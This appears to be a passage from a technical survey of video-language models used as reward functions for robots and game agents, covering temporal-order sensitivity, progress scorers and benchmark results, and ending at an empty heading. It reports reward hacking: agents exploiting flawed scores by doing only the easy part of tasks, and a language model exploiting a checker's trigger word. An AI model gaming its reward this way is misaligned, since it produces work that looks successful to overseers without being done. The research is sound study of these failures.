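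Some current encoders struggle even to tell a video from its reverse. In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-Embedding, an 8-billion-parameter model that turns texts and videos into vectors. Given a description of a short action, the model ranked the right clip first 89.5% of the time. The figure fell to 55.5% when they added a reversed copy of every clip. A model that always found the right footage but guessed its direction would score 50%.

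The embeddings show how little a reward could gain from direction in this model. Let $d_v$ be the difference between the embeddings of a clip and its reversed copy, and $d_t$ the difference between the embeddings of their two captions, such as "a hand pushes a cup" and "a hand pulls a cup". Each caption should give its own clip a higher score than the other one. The two score gaps add up to

$$d_v \cdot d_t = \|d_v\|\,\|d_t\|\cos(d_v, d_t)$$

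On average, $d_v$ has a length of 0.29, $d_t$ has a length of 0.67, and the cosine between them is 0.089. Multiplying these averages gives about 0.017, or less than 0.01 per caption. An agent rewarded for pushing a cup would receive only about 0.01 more for pushing it than for the same footage in reverse. The captions are far enough apart, so the weakness is mostly on the video side.

Oyama and colleagues then trained the model to separate each clip from its reversed copy while keeping all embeddings close to their original positions. This raised retrieval success with the reversed copies present from 55.5% to 63.2%, and ordinary retrieval did not worsen. Retrieval of opposite actions also improved by 11 and 13 points on two datasets the model had not trained on.

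On Vinoground, where paired captions contain the same events in a different order, the improvement was only 2.4 points. An item counts as correct only if the model picks the right clip for each caption and the right caption for each clip, so random scoring would succeed 16.7% of the time. The model stayed below that rate even after training. This result would be expected if the model had learned more about the direction of motion but very little about the order of events.

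### Motion information fades toward the output

The final embedding may contain less information about motion than the layers before it. Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, froze several vision encoders and trained a small classifier, or probe, to tell from their features whether a video was playing forwards or backwards. The test videos show irreversible events, and people judge their direction correctly 89.2% of the time.

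The researchers tested InternVideo2 at two stages of training. The probe was right 81.1% of the time after the model had learned from video alone, but only 49.5% of the time after contrastive training with captions. The probe still worked on the middle layers, but its accuracy fell sharply after the 25th layer and was at chance in the last one. Oyama and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in Qwen3-VL-Embedding. Action retrieval works best with features from around layer 28 of 36 and then gets worse, while retrieval on MSR-VTT keeps improving up to the output.

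This is a serious obstacle for a reward from text, because the training aligns only the final embeddings with text. A reward from a demonstration compares two videos, so a designer could use features from a middle layer instead.

InternVideo2 does retain some of this information, however. When Han and colleagues fed features from the caption-trained version into a language model and trained that model on the task, it reached 82.6%. But cosine similarity, which isn't trained on the task, weighs every difference between two vectors by its size, so a difference that a trained classifier can find may barely affect the reward.

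In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) traced information about playback direction through Qwen2.5-VL, a generative model that answers questions about videos. A probe identified the direction with 73.1% accuracy from the vision encoder's features, but with only 51% to 53% accuracy from late layers of the language model. The researchers conclude that the model's priors about how events normally unfold override the visual input. For camera motion, the probe reached only 39.3% accuracy at the vision encoder, where guessing gives 25%, and did no better at later stages.

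The 73.1% seems to contradict Han and colleagues, whose probe scored 50.7% on Qwen2.5-VL's encoder. Differences between the probes probably explain the gap. This encoder processes frames almost separately, and Sethuraman and colleagues found no attention between them. Their probe received the frame features as a sequence, so it could compare early and late frames itself. Han and colleagues' probe took a weighted average over all frames, which loses the order unless the features encode it. The test videos also differed. If the probes do explain the gap, the 73.1% shows that the frames together contain the direction, but not that the encoder computes it, and a reward that averages these features would lose it.

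### What shuffling the frames can show

If a model uses the order of the frames, shuffling them should hurt its performance. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) tested four generative models before and after several kinds of reinforcement learning, on questions about simulated collisions and real videos. They gave the models the frames in their true order, the same frames shuffled, or no frames. In 38 of 41 comparisons, the confidence interval for the advantage of the true order included zero. The estimated advantage was positive in 22 cases and negative in 17.

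One of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 37.1% of the collision questions correctly with ordered frames and 40.0% with shuffled ones. After training, it scored 41.9% with ordered frames and 42.9% with shuffled ones. Its accuracy without any frames rose from 17.1% to 27.6%, so at least part of what it learned did not depend on the video.

These results don't prove that the models can't perceive order. The collision test has only 105 questions, which makes the intervals wide, and some questions don't depend on order. As Sadhu and Cooper point out, the frames may also reveal their order after shuffling. For example, a person could sort pictures of a burning candle by its height.

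*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) finds that some video-language models get the order of events from the position numbers attached to the frames rather than from the pictures. Reversing the numbers while leaving the pictures in place lowers their scores as much as reversing the pictures. A drop in score after shuffling the frames therefore doesn't show that a model registers how one picture leads to the next. Relying on the numbers is harmless when a camera records a robot, because the numbers are then correct.

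For a reward, the most useful version of the test takes a successful attempt at the actual task and swaps two whole subtasks, with each still playing forwards. This changes little besides the order of events and the cut between the subtasks. Shuffling all the frames also destroys the motion, so a lower score could reflect either the lost motion or the changed order.

Sethuraman and colleagues similarly rearranged the steps in cooking videos, then asked people and six models which step came first, which came last and what the overall order was. People answered 94.9% of the questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.1%, and the other five models between 13.6% and 24.5%. When trials with blank or unrelated videos are included, more than half of each model's errors were answers that matched the recipe's usual order. A model with this bias would be a poor judge of a robot that did the steps in the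 wrong order, because the instruction normally describes the usual order.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But *The Shape of Time* (2026) gives examples in which Qwen3.5 still misses differences between a video and its reversal, such as which way a child is turning.

### Comparing an attempt with a demonstration

When the goal is a demonstration video, weaknesses in the text encoder no longer matter. The reward can still be insensitive to order if two videos with the same content in a different order have nearly the same embedding. Oyama and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.951 between Qwen3-VL-Embedding's embeddings of a clip and its reversed copy.

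The reversed demonstration's score of 0.951 is too high if a correct attempt scores lower. A perfect copy of the demonstration would score 1, but a robot's correct attempt in another kitchen might score only 0.90 because the table and the arm look different. The reversed demonstration is less likely to outscore a correct attempt if the encoder's embedding changes more when a video is reversed.

A large change in the embedding is useful only if it reflects the change in the action. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) measured how often a classifier switched to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling, when a video was reversed. They multiplied this rate by the distance between the embeddings of the original and reversed videos. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1, two video encoders trained without text, scored nine times as high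 as VideoPrism and 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in missing pixels. V-JEPA also fills in missing parts of a video, but predicts their embeddings instead of their pixels. The researchers think it learns the direction of time by predicting later parts from earlier ones.

A stable embedding can also be misleading. When the researchers blanked out random blocks of the video, VideoPrism's embedding kept a cosine similarity above 0.98 with that of the original, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 2.7%. A reward based on that similarity would rate the damaged video as an almost perfect match, even though the classifier could rarely identify the action from its features.

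V-JEPA 2 looks like the better choice for judging movement against a demonstration, but it has no text encoder, so it can't score an attempt against a sentence. The tests with reversed videos mostly used short clips of single actions. Their results are consistent with RoboCLIP's copying of arcs and wrist twirls, which requires sensitivity to posture or motion, but they don't show how much V-JEPA 2's embedding would change if a robot repaired a machine before switching it off instead of after.

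## Processes, partial progress and setbacks

A single similarity score between two videos doesn't show how an attempt progressed, even if the encoder registers order. That progress is most of what matters for some *process goals*, whose fulfilment depends on what happens along the way as well as on how things end. When a robot wipes a table, for example, each stroke should remove some of the stain, and a stroke that smears it undoes part of the work. Pouring a drink without spilling is also a process goal, because a full glass in the last frame doesn't show whether any of the drink landed on the floor. A useful score for such a goal has to rise partway with partial progress, stay level when nothing is achieved, and fall after a setback.

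### A score for every step

RoboCLIP's reward arrives only once per episode and is also a poor guide to partial success. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected two failures, two near misses and two successes for each of 17 Meta-World tasks and checked whether reward models ranked the three groups correctly. RoboCLIP's rankings had a correlation of 0.00 with the correct order, on a scale from −1 to 1.

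Newer models estimate at every step how much of the task is done, using the video up to that moment:

$$\hat{p}_t = R(g, o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Here $g$ is the instruction and $\hat{p}_t$ usually runs from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. Because the input includes earlier frames, two episodes that reach the same scene by different routes can get different scores, whereas a single-frame reward would give that scene the same score in both.

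Many of these models no longer compare separate video and text embeddings either. *Video-Language Critic* (2024; journal version 2025) feeds the features of all frames and the caption into one transformer that outputs a score for each moment. An earlier attempt used separate embeddings and cosine similarity, but the paper reports that the video embedding lost too much information about whether the robot had completed the task.

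Many of these models learn from the same kind of label as the progress model of Wu and colleagues, in which frame $t$ of a successful demonstration with $T$ frames counts as $t/T$ of the task. This label needs no manual annotation, but it measures elapsed time rather than progress. If a demonstrator hesitates for the first half of the video, the labels still rise to 0.5 even though the task has not advanced.

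### When a clock would do as well

If all the demonstrations have a similar length, a model can fit the labels by counting frames and ignoring the images. The usual test, value-order correlation (VOC), wouldn't expose this. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced VOC to measure how well the scores for a successful video agree with the order of its frames, so a model that only counts frames gets a perfect 1.

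*Video-Language Critic* has a loss that a clock can partly satisfy. With $S_t$ for the score after $t$ frames, one part of the loss is

$$\alpha \sum_{t} \max(S_t - S_{t+1},\, 0)$$

where $\alpha$ sets its weight. Scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 incur a penalty of 0.1 before weighting, for the one drop. Scores that only rise incur none, whatever makes them rise. The other part is a contrastive loss that compares the score of the whole video across captions, with failed attempts as additional wrong matches. This is what rules out a pure clock, since a clock would score a failure as highly as a success of the same length.

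However, the contrastive part applies only to complete videos. A score that climbs steadily in every video, but more steeply in those that match the caption, could satisfy both parts. If the robot drops an object and picks it up again during a successful demonstration, the loss penalizes the model for lowering its score at the drop.

The reward was still useful. *Video-Language Critic* reports an experiment on six Meta-World tasks that the reward model had not seen. Agents were evaluated at the point where an agent trained with the benchmark's hand-written reward would have solved each task. They succeeded 72% of the time with the learned score added to a sparse success reward, 41% with the sparse reward alone, and 50% with a fine-tuned RoboCLIP. Each figure has an uncertainty of around ten percentage points. Most Meta-World tasks involve no setbacks, so the flaw in the loss would rarely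 matter there.

### Making the clock wrong

ReWiND adds training videos in which progress rises and then falls. It takes the beginning of a demonstration and appends the last few frames of that clip in reverse. From a ten-frame demonstration, for example, it might keep the first six frames and then add frames 5, 4 and 3. The labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, whereas labels based on elapsed time would reach 0.9 at the ninth frame. If the robot has just grasped a cup, the reversed frames look a bit like the robot letting go of it. Videos of other tasks get the label 0 throughout.

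The model also gets less information about time than a transformer normally would, because only the first frame has a position code. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model needs some position information to distinguish pushing from pulling. A code on the first frame alone doesn't help the model tell which of two events in the middle of a video came first.

The table shows how removing the reversed clips or adding codes for every frame affected results on the 17 unseen tasks. Both columns are rank correlations.

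| Version of ReWiND | Scores against time, in successful demonstrations | Ranking of failures, near misses and successes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| No reversed clips | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Position codes on all frames | 0.85 | 0.71 |

With all the position codes, the scores followed time more closely and separated good attempts from bad ones less well, as one would expect if the model had learned to score progress by elapsed time. With only six videos per task, the sizes of these differences are uncertain. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training with ReWiND's reward raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%, although a person also told the agent when it had succeeded.

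Ma and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the percentage of the task completed in each of 30 frames. When the frames were in order, the model tended to return steadily rising numbers even for failed attempts. Their method, GVL, removes this cue by shuffling every frame except the first. The first frame stays in place to mark the start, because many videos would be equally plausible backwards.

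When the frames are shuffled, a low VOC suggests that the attempt failed, because the model could not find steady progress in them. Ma and colleagues tested this on six simulated two-arm tasks, with 1,000 attempts per task from a policy that succeeded about half the time. Treating a VOC below 0.5 as a failure classified 71% of the attempts correctly, compared with 62% when they showed the same model the full video and asked whether the robot had succeeded. Without shuffling, successes and failures had nearly the same VOC. An attempt that moves smoothly toward the wrong place could still pass the shuffled test, because its frames are also easy to put in order.

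Shuffling the frames is a drawback for goals that unfold over time, because the model's input no longer shows how one frame leads to the next. GVL uses the original order only to check the model's scores afterwards.

### Learning from failed attempts

A reversed demonstration is an unrealistic example of failure. A dropped cup falls faster than the robot lifted it, may roll away, and leaves the gripper in the air. Real failures would be better training data, but it is hard to judge how much progress the robot has made at each moment of a failed attempt.

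*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for such labels by comparing whole attempts. Its model, Robometer, learns progress at each frame from successful demonstrations. It also learns to pick which of two videos better fulfils the instruction, so a failed attempt only has to be ranked below a successful one. Reversed clips and videos of other tasks provide further pairs. Every video in a pair has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

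The researchers tested three versions to find out which parts of the training mattered. They used their own collection of 976 videos, recorded at three institutions in scenes that were not in the training data. The videos show five types of robot as well as human hands, and three of these six were also missing from the training data. The ranking column shows Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the final scores put every pair of attempts at a task in the right order and 0 if they get as many pairs wrong as right.

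| Training | VOC | Ranking of attempts | Average gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking score doubled while the VOC barely changed, so a researcher who measured only the VOC would have judged the three versions about equally good.

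*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third source of labels. For simulated videos, it calculates progress from the distance between the gripper and the object and the distance between the object and its goal. It also inserts random actions into expert demonstrations, and the label drops when the robot knocks the object away, however long the video has been running. For real videos, where these distances weren't available, it uses time labels and reversed stretches.

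At each step, SOLE-R1 receives the instruction, the first frame, a window of recent frames and its previous progress estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed and then gives a new estimate. During training, the researchers sometimes left out the previous estimate so that the model would not rely on it too much. Events between the first frame and the window can affect the new estimate only through the previous one, and a number such as 40% doesn't record whether the robot has already switched off a machine.

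Schroeder and colleagues had agents learn 40 tasks starting from random behavior, with SOLE-R1's estimates as the only reward. The agents reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with seven when GPT-5 supplied the reward. A version of SOLE-R1 trained only on expert videos and simple reversals gave high scores to unsuccessful agents more often than the full version did. Reversed clips therefore do not seem to fully replace examples of failures in which the robot does something new, though this version's training data was also less varied.

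### Progress scores on real robots

Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K for their November 2026 survey of robotic reward models, to test whether scores follow the task when success doesn't simply increase with time. It contains 1,117 videos of five types of robot, controlled by learned policies, attempting 52 tasks. Annotators marked every completion, failed attempt and loss, and a set of rules turned these marks into a reference score over time. The reference score falls if the robot knocks over something that was supposed to stay in place. If the task only required an action, such as pressing a bell, the credit remains after the robot moves on.

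The benchmark concentrates on four situations that are rare or unlabelled in ordinary test data:

- The robot makes the right motion without the effect, for instance wiping with an empty gripper.
- It breaks a constraint, such as putting an object in the wrong basket.
- It achieves something and later loses it.
- The camera doesn't show the part of the scene that decides the matter.

The researchers tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen are specialized reward models, including Robometer, SOLE-R1, GVL and Wu and colleagues' models. Seven are general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The last, Jev 1.14, returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers. The researchers did not test RoboCLIP, *Video-Language Critic* or ReWiND, so the results don't directly cover rewards based on video-text similarity.

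The best evaluators were good at judging whole attempts. In the 28 tasks where attempts differed in how much of the task the robot had completed, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the most complete attempt the highest final score in 85% of tasks. Flora-Rewarder, a specialized model that grades episodes from 1 to 5, did so in 75%, and a random choice would have been right in 44%. Among the tenth of all attempts that Robometer scored highest, every one was a complete success, compared with 47% of a random selection. Two other specialized models, ProcVLM and VLAC-8B, did no better than random at selecting successful attempts this way.

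**Scores at each step.** The researchers then checked whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction as the reference in each of the 17,381 one-second steps in which the reference changed. The reference fell in 1,702 of these steps. The last column of the table gives the F1 score for falls, which is high only if an evaluator detects most real falls and reports few false ones. RoboReward grades episodes from 1 to 5, and VLAC-Cut learned from videos with annotated failures and recoveries. The general-purpose models and Jev received the whole video in order.

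| Evaluator | Type | VOC | Ranking of final scores | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Control that ignores the video | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wu and colleagues' progress model | Specialized | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| SOLE-R1 | Specialized | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| VLAC-Cut | Specialized | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| GVL, with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Specialized | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RoboReward | Specialized | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
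| Robometer | Specialized | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Flora-Rewarder | Specialized | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Jev 1.14 | Fixed answers | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General-purpose | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General-purpose | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

None of the evaluators detects falls reliably. RoboReward's five grades are too coarse to register most changes, but 93% of the attempts it scored in the top tenth were complete successes. Wu and colleagues' single-frame model left its output unchanged in 73% of the steps. Nine of the 18 specialized evaluators that can work from one camera had a lower average F1 score for rises and falls than a program that always predicts a rise.

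The benchmark probably makes the evaluators look somewhat worse at this than they are. About half of the falls occur when an attempt fails and the rules withdraw the provisional credit given during it. An evaluator that never gave that credit has nothing to withdraw, but its unchanged score counts as a miss.

The clearest setbacks are those in which the robot undoes something it had achieved, such as by knocking over a shelf of books. Only 66 of the falls, from seven attempts, are of this kind. Robometer's score dropped in 55% of these steps. VLAC-Cut, the specialized single-camera evaluator that did best on falls in general, detected only 15%.

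Wrong placements were harder to detect. Of the 54 cases where progress fell after a wrong placement, no specialized evaluator caught more than half, and general-purpose models that received the whole video caught at most 6%. In one video, the robot releases a product into the wrong basket and Claude Opus 5.5's progress estimate rises to full completion. Unlike a dropped object, a wrong placement looks like progress unless one compares the basket with the instruction, and knowing more about how the scene changed over time wouldn't help with that comparison.

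Liang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step scores follow the time elapsed in an attempt more closely than the state of the task. Their most direct evidence comes from 131 attempts in which the robot lost progress or didn't finish. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the scores correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the reference in most of these attempts. This happened in 75% of attempts for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. However, the difference between the two correlations was small, with a median of at most 0.05 for every evaluator.

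Hiding the decisive part of the scene made 24 of 26 evaluators worse at judging direction, and none of them can report that it lacks enough evidence. With no view of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still predicted progress in 55% to 99% of the steps when they had to compare two neighboring frames, partly because the prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" as answers. When the same models scored the whole video, their estimates stayed nearly constant. Additional cameras helped most of the specialized models that accept several views.

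A researcher choosing good recordings for a robot to imitate needs only a correct ranking of whole attempts, and the best evaluators rank them fairly well. But if an agent is trained with a reward at each step, the reward must come at the right moments, because the agent will search for behavior that earns it at the wrong ones.

### Retreating for a better grasp

Suppose a robot has gripped a drawer handle crookedly and must back away to grip it again. How a progress score should change depends on what it measures. If it measures how much of the task is done, it should stay level, since the drawer hasn't moved. If it measures how soon the robot is likely to finish, it should fall when the grip goes wrong and rise as the robot backs away.

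The training labels determine whether a model rewards a retreat, often by accident. SOLE-R1's labels for simulated videos depend partly on the distance between gripper and object, so a retreat lowers them. Time labels rise during any retreat in a successful demonstration, whether or not it was useful. ReWiND's reversed clips pair falling labels with grippers backing away from objects, which is also what a sensible retreat looks like. As noted in the survey, a model that first writes down the remaining steps can credit a retreat if its list includes one.

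A temporary dip in the score doesn't necessarily change which behavior is best. Suppose an agent with a crooked grip on the drawer handle receives a score of 0.5 at each of the remaining 60 steps. Staying put earns 30. Retreating for ten steps at 0.4, then opening the drawer at an average score of 0.8, earns 4 + 40 = 44. But an agent that retreats and then grips the handle just as badly earns 4 + 25 = 29, slightly less than by staying put. Until the agent learns to regrasp well, retreating tends to lower its total reward, which discourages it from practicing.

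### Stirring and scrubbing

The fifth turn of a stirring spoon may look exactly like the first. Such frames can't be put back in order once they are shuffled, so GVL could reject a perfect performance. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their measure suits tasks without repetition, and name wiping and stirring as difficult. Wiping up a visible stain is easier to judge because the stain shrinks, as long as the cloth or the arm doesn't hide it.

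If the instruction is to stir for 30 seconds, progress depends largely on elapsed time. Any measure that prevents a model from using elapsed time then removes information it needs. A better score would check separately whether the spoon is moving through the soup, using a short window of frames, and whether it has moved for long enough, using a timer.

Evidence on how current models handle repeated motions is limited. ReWiND gave poor scores to a successful demonstration in which a two-armed robot picked up a sponge, passed it from one hand to the other and scrubbed a plate. Zhang and colleagues blame a lack of two-armed robots in the training data, a partly hidden sponge and a bad camera position, so the repeated scrubbing may not have been the problem.

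Robometer did better in a failure-detection test of 100 attempts at seven tasks, with F1 scores of 0.90 for stirring a pot and 0.83 for pouring pebbles. These scores are encouraging, but the test had only about 14 attempts per task, and many of the failures were drops or spills, which a model can detect without judging the stirring itself.

### Ending where the task began

When a task is to open a drawer, put something in and close it again, the first and last frames look the same. Time labels give the first frame a value near 0 and the last frame a value of 1. A model that receives only the current frame can't fit both labels, and the prediction that minimizes squared error is about 0.5 for both frames. A model that receives the whole video can fit both labels, but only by using the frames in between.

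Reversed clips can interfere with this. For example, in a 100-frame demonstration of checking a drawer, the robot might open it for 50 frames and close it for 50. If the program plays the video to the middle and then backwards, the result also shows a drawer opening and closing. But in the second half, its progress labels fall from 0.5 to nearly 0, while the original's rise from 0.5 to 1. A model trained on both versions equally often does best by predicting 0.5 throughout the second half. If the robot puts a spoon in the drawer, the two versions look different, but the model has to detect the spoon to tell them apart.

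In one RRM-Bench-1K video, a robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer and closes it. Claude Opus 5.5's final estimate was 1.00 with the front camera, which showed every step, and 0.04 with a wrist camera, which missed the placement. Both recordings show the same attempt and are equally long, so elapsed time can't explain the difference. The drawer was closed by the end, so the model evidently used earlier frames to judge whether the opener was inside. This is only one example, but a score based on a single frame can't make this kind of judgment.

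It also depends on the model receiving a frame that shows the decisive moment. Robometer's eight frames are more than eight seconds apart in a one-minute video, and a robot can drop a bottle opener into a drawer in less time. Schroeder and colleagues list missed brief events among the recurring errors of the models they examined, including their own.

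## What an agent learns from a score that accepts the wrong sequence

Suppose a maintenance robot should turn off a machine before servicing it, and a video encoder scores 1,000 of its early attempts. In 10 attempts, the robot does both steps in the right order and scores 0.90. In 50, it services the machine first and scores 0.88. In the other 940, it does neither and scores 0.30. Every correct attempt ranks above every failure, so anyone who needed ten good recordings could take the top ten.

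Training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever scores above average, and the average here is 0.335. The right order beats that by 0.565 and the wrong order by 0.545, so both become more likely at nearly the same rate, but the wrong order starts out five times as common. Once the robot services the machine while it is still running in most episodes, switching to the right order would gain only 0.02 per episode.

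Huang and colleagues argued in 2024 that rewarding an agent for behavior that doesn't fulfil the instruction (a *false positive*) does more harm than failing to reward behavior that does (a *false negative*).

### High scores for spoiled videos

Huang and colleagues worked with games instead of robots. They fine-tuned CLIP and its video-text counterpart, X-CLIP, on footage of expert play paired with matching instructions. They then turned correct pairs of video and instruction into mismatched ones by playing the video backwards or adding "do not" to the instruction. They also joined two clips and their two instructions, then swapped the clips or left one out, so that the video showed the subtasks in the wrong order or only half of the task.

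The spoiled pairs still received high similarity scores, even though the researchers had used pairs like them as wrong examples in training. This agrees with *Test of Time*, where most encoders recognized two events but performed at about chance level in identifying which came first.

### Training in three games

The researchers then used the scores to train agents in Montezuma's Revenge, Minigrid and Crafter. The first is an old platform game in which the player climbs ladders, dodges a skull and fetches keys. In the Minigrid task, the agent must touch at least three objects in a set order, and in Crafter it must survive in a simple two-dimensional world.

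In each game, the agent followed a walkthrough one sentence at a time. A pointer moved to the next sentence once the agent had collected 2.0 points of similarity reward for the current one. This keeps the sentences in order, but not the steps described within each sentence. The pointer can also easily move by mistake, since five game steps with an undeserved reward of 0.4 each are enough to advance it.

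Pixl2R bases its reward on the current frame, and ELLM- on a recent stretch of play. X-CLIP did no better than CLIP, and only about a fifth of the clips it accepted in Crafter and Minigrid were correct, so the researchers used CLIP for both rewards. In ELLM-, a recurrent network processes CLIP's features frame by frame and can use their order, but the network isn't a pretrained video-language encoder like the one in RoboCLIP.

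The score in the table combines the success rates of all subtasks, so one lucky episode has little effect on it. Every agent learned with PPO and also received the game's own sparse reward.

| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity (a bonus for new observations) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R, current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
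| ELLM-, recent trajectory | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM- and curiosity | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

The trajectory reward did better than the frame reward in all three games, but agents trained without either did at least as well. In Montezuma, ELLM- and plain PPO performed almost equally. The losses in the other two games were larger, but accepting the wrong order isn't the only possible cause. The encoder handled Minigrid's abstract shapes so poorly that it also missed many real successes. In Crafter, the fixed walkthrough was itself a handicap because it didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacked.

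ELLM-'s lead over Pixl2R doesn't prove that it used the order of frames either. In every game, a larger share of the test clips that ELLM- accepted were correct, so its lead may come from making fewer mistakes of all kinds.

In Crafter, 98% of the accepted clips were correct, and the agents still did badly. That figure can mislead because it depends on how often the agent fulfils the instruction. Suppose an encoder accepts 97% of correct clips and 0.5% of incorrect ones. If one clip in five is correct, as might be the case in a test set, 98% of the clips it accepts are correct. That falls to 16% if an untrained agent fulfils the instruction in one clip out of a thousand.

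The agent compounds the effect of the score's errors by seeking out behavior that the score wrongly rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards across large parts of the map, even for falling off cliffs. They also learned to do only the easiest part of an instruction, such as moving in the right direction, and to skip the well-timed jump. Completing part of the task produced a high enough similarity score to reinforce this behavior.

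### A reward that ignores order

A learned encoder makes many kinds of mistakes at once. To separate them, Huang and colleagues replaced the encoder with a program that read the player's position from the game. One version rewarded each step of the walkthrough only after all the earlier ones. A second version added small rewards for coming near the right place. A third rewarded the steps in any order.

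The agents had to get through three rooms of Montezuma and leave by a door. The last column shows how much reward they collected during training, so it is higher for agents that learned sooner.

| Rewards | Reached the exit | Reward over training |
|---|---|---|
| Game only | 0% | All failed |
| Curiosity | 100% | 0.550 |
| Walkthrough in order | 100% | 0.287 |
| Curiosity and walkthrough in order | 100% | 0.608 |
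| Curiosity and walkthrough, with rewards for near misses | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Curiosity and walkthrough in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

When the reward ignored the order of the instructions, the agent kept pursuing the last one, "walk left to the door", without the key that opens it. This is the clearest evidence that ignoring order can ruin training, since it was the program's only mistake. The comparison with near misses is less conclusive because those rewards were smaller.

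The order-blind reward didn't change which behavior was best, because an agent that completed every step would still have earned the most. The agent never found that behavior, probably in part because discounting can make a quick walk to a locked door look better than a long detour for the key.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the game enforces the order, because the door stays shut without the key. The maintenance robot's task does not, so a reward that ignores order would score a wrong sequence as highly as the right one, in addition to guiding learning poorly.

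Even when the walkthrough was correct, agents rewarded only for following it learned more slowly than curious agents, which discovered that they could jump straight to a rope instead of taking the ladder and the conveyor belt. Rewarding a prescribed sequence is useful when the sequence matters, but otherwise it can keep the agent from finding a shortcut.

### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

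An agent whose success goes unrewarded is roughly where it would have been without the reward, but an agent rewarded for a failure has a reason to reach a useless state and stay there. Huang and colleagues support this intuition with a result from earlier work on learning with heuristics.

A heuristic $h(s)$ is an estimate of the future reward from state $s$. It is *pessimistic* if the best available action always leads to at least as much as it promises:

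$$\max_a \big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]\big) \ge h(s)$$

Adding the heuristic to the reward introduces a bias, which has an upper bound proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t \ge 1} (\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t) - h(s_t)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t) - \tilde{V}^*(s_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $V^*$ is the best achievable return in the original task, $\tilde{V}^*$ is the best achievable return once the heuristic is part of the reward, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is larger when the heuristic has less influence. The first sum follows the best policy $\pi^*$, and estimates that are too low make it larger. The second follows the agent's own policy $\pi$. It can't exceed zero if the heuristic is pessimistic, but a false positive can make it positive. Since the agent learns to seek states with inflated estimates, it may then visit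 more of them, which increases the error further.

The argument has two weak points. A higher upper bound doesn't mean the agent does worse. The argument also assumes that identifiable states show whether the agent has fulfilled an instruction. This is reasonable in Montezuma, where the player either has the key or doesn't, but not for the maintenance robot. The proof therefore doesn't cover the goals that most require a trajectory score. The researchers acknowledge that some readers may find the assumption strong.

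They also compared the two errors in an experiment. One version removed a percentage of the rewarded subgoals. The other kept all the subgoals and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of places on the map. The false positives hurt more, but the comparison is uneven because a map has far more places than subgoals.

Research on language models, which often learn from imperfect automatic checkers, supports a narrower claim. If errors are random, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that learning mostly depends on

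$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

and still moves in the right direction, only more slowly, as long as $J$ is above zero. Both errors count equally in this formula. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested many combinations on programming tasks. With 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, the reward peaked at 0.896, and with the rates exchanged it peaked at 0.878. The paper doesn't treat such differences as evidence of a general preference for one error over the other.

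In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude from 58 studies that whether the learner can trigger the error on purpose matters more. In one experiment they review, a checker accepted any answer containing a certain trigger word, and the model's success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that the model no longer exploited such a trigger when it worked only half the time.

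An agent can exploit an encoder that can't distinguish the order of events, because the encoder accepts the wrong order every time. If the wrong order is easier, the agent can repeat it. Rewarding half-finished tasks carries a similar risk. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that rewarding partly correct outputs can slow learning if the model initially produces them noticeably more often than fully correct ones. A repair task meets this condition, since almost any robot picks up a tool more often than it completes a repair.

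### Paying once, above a threshold

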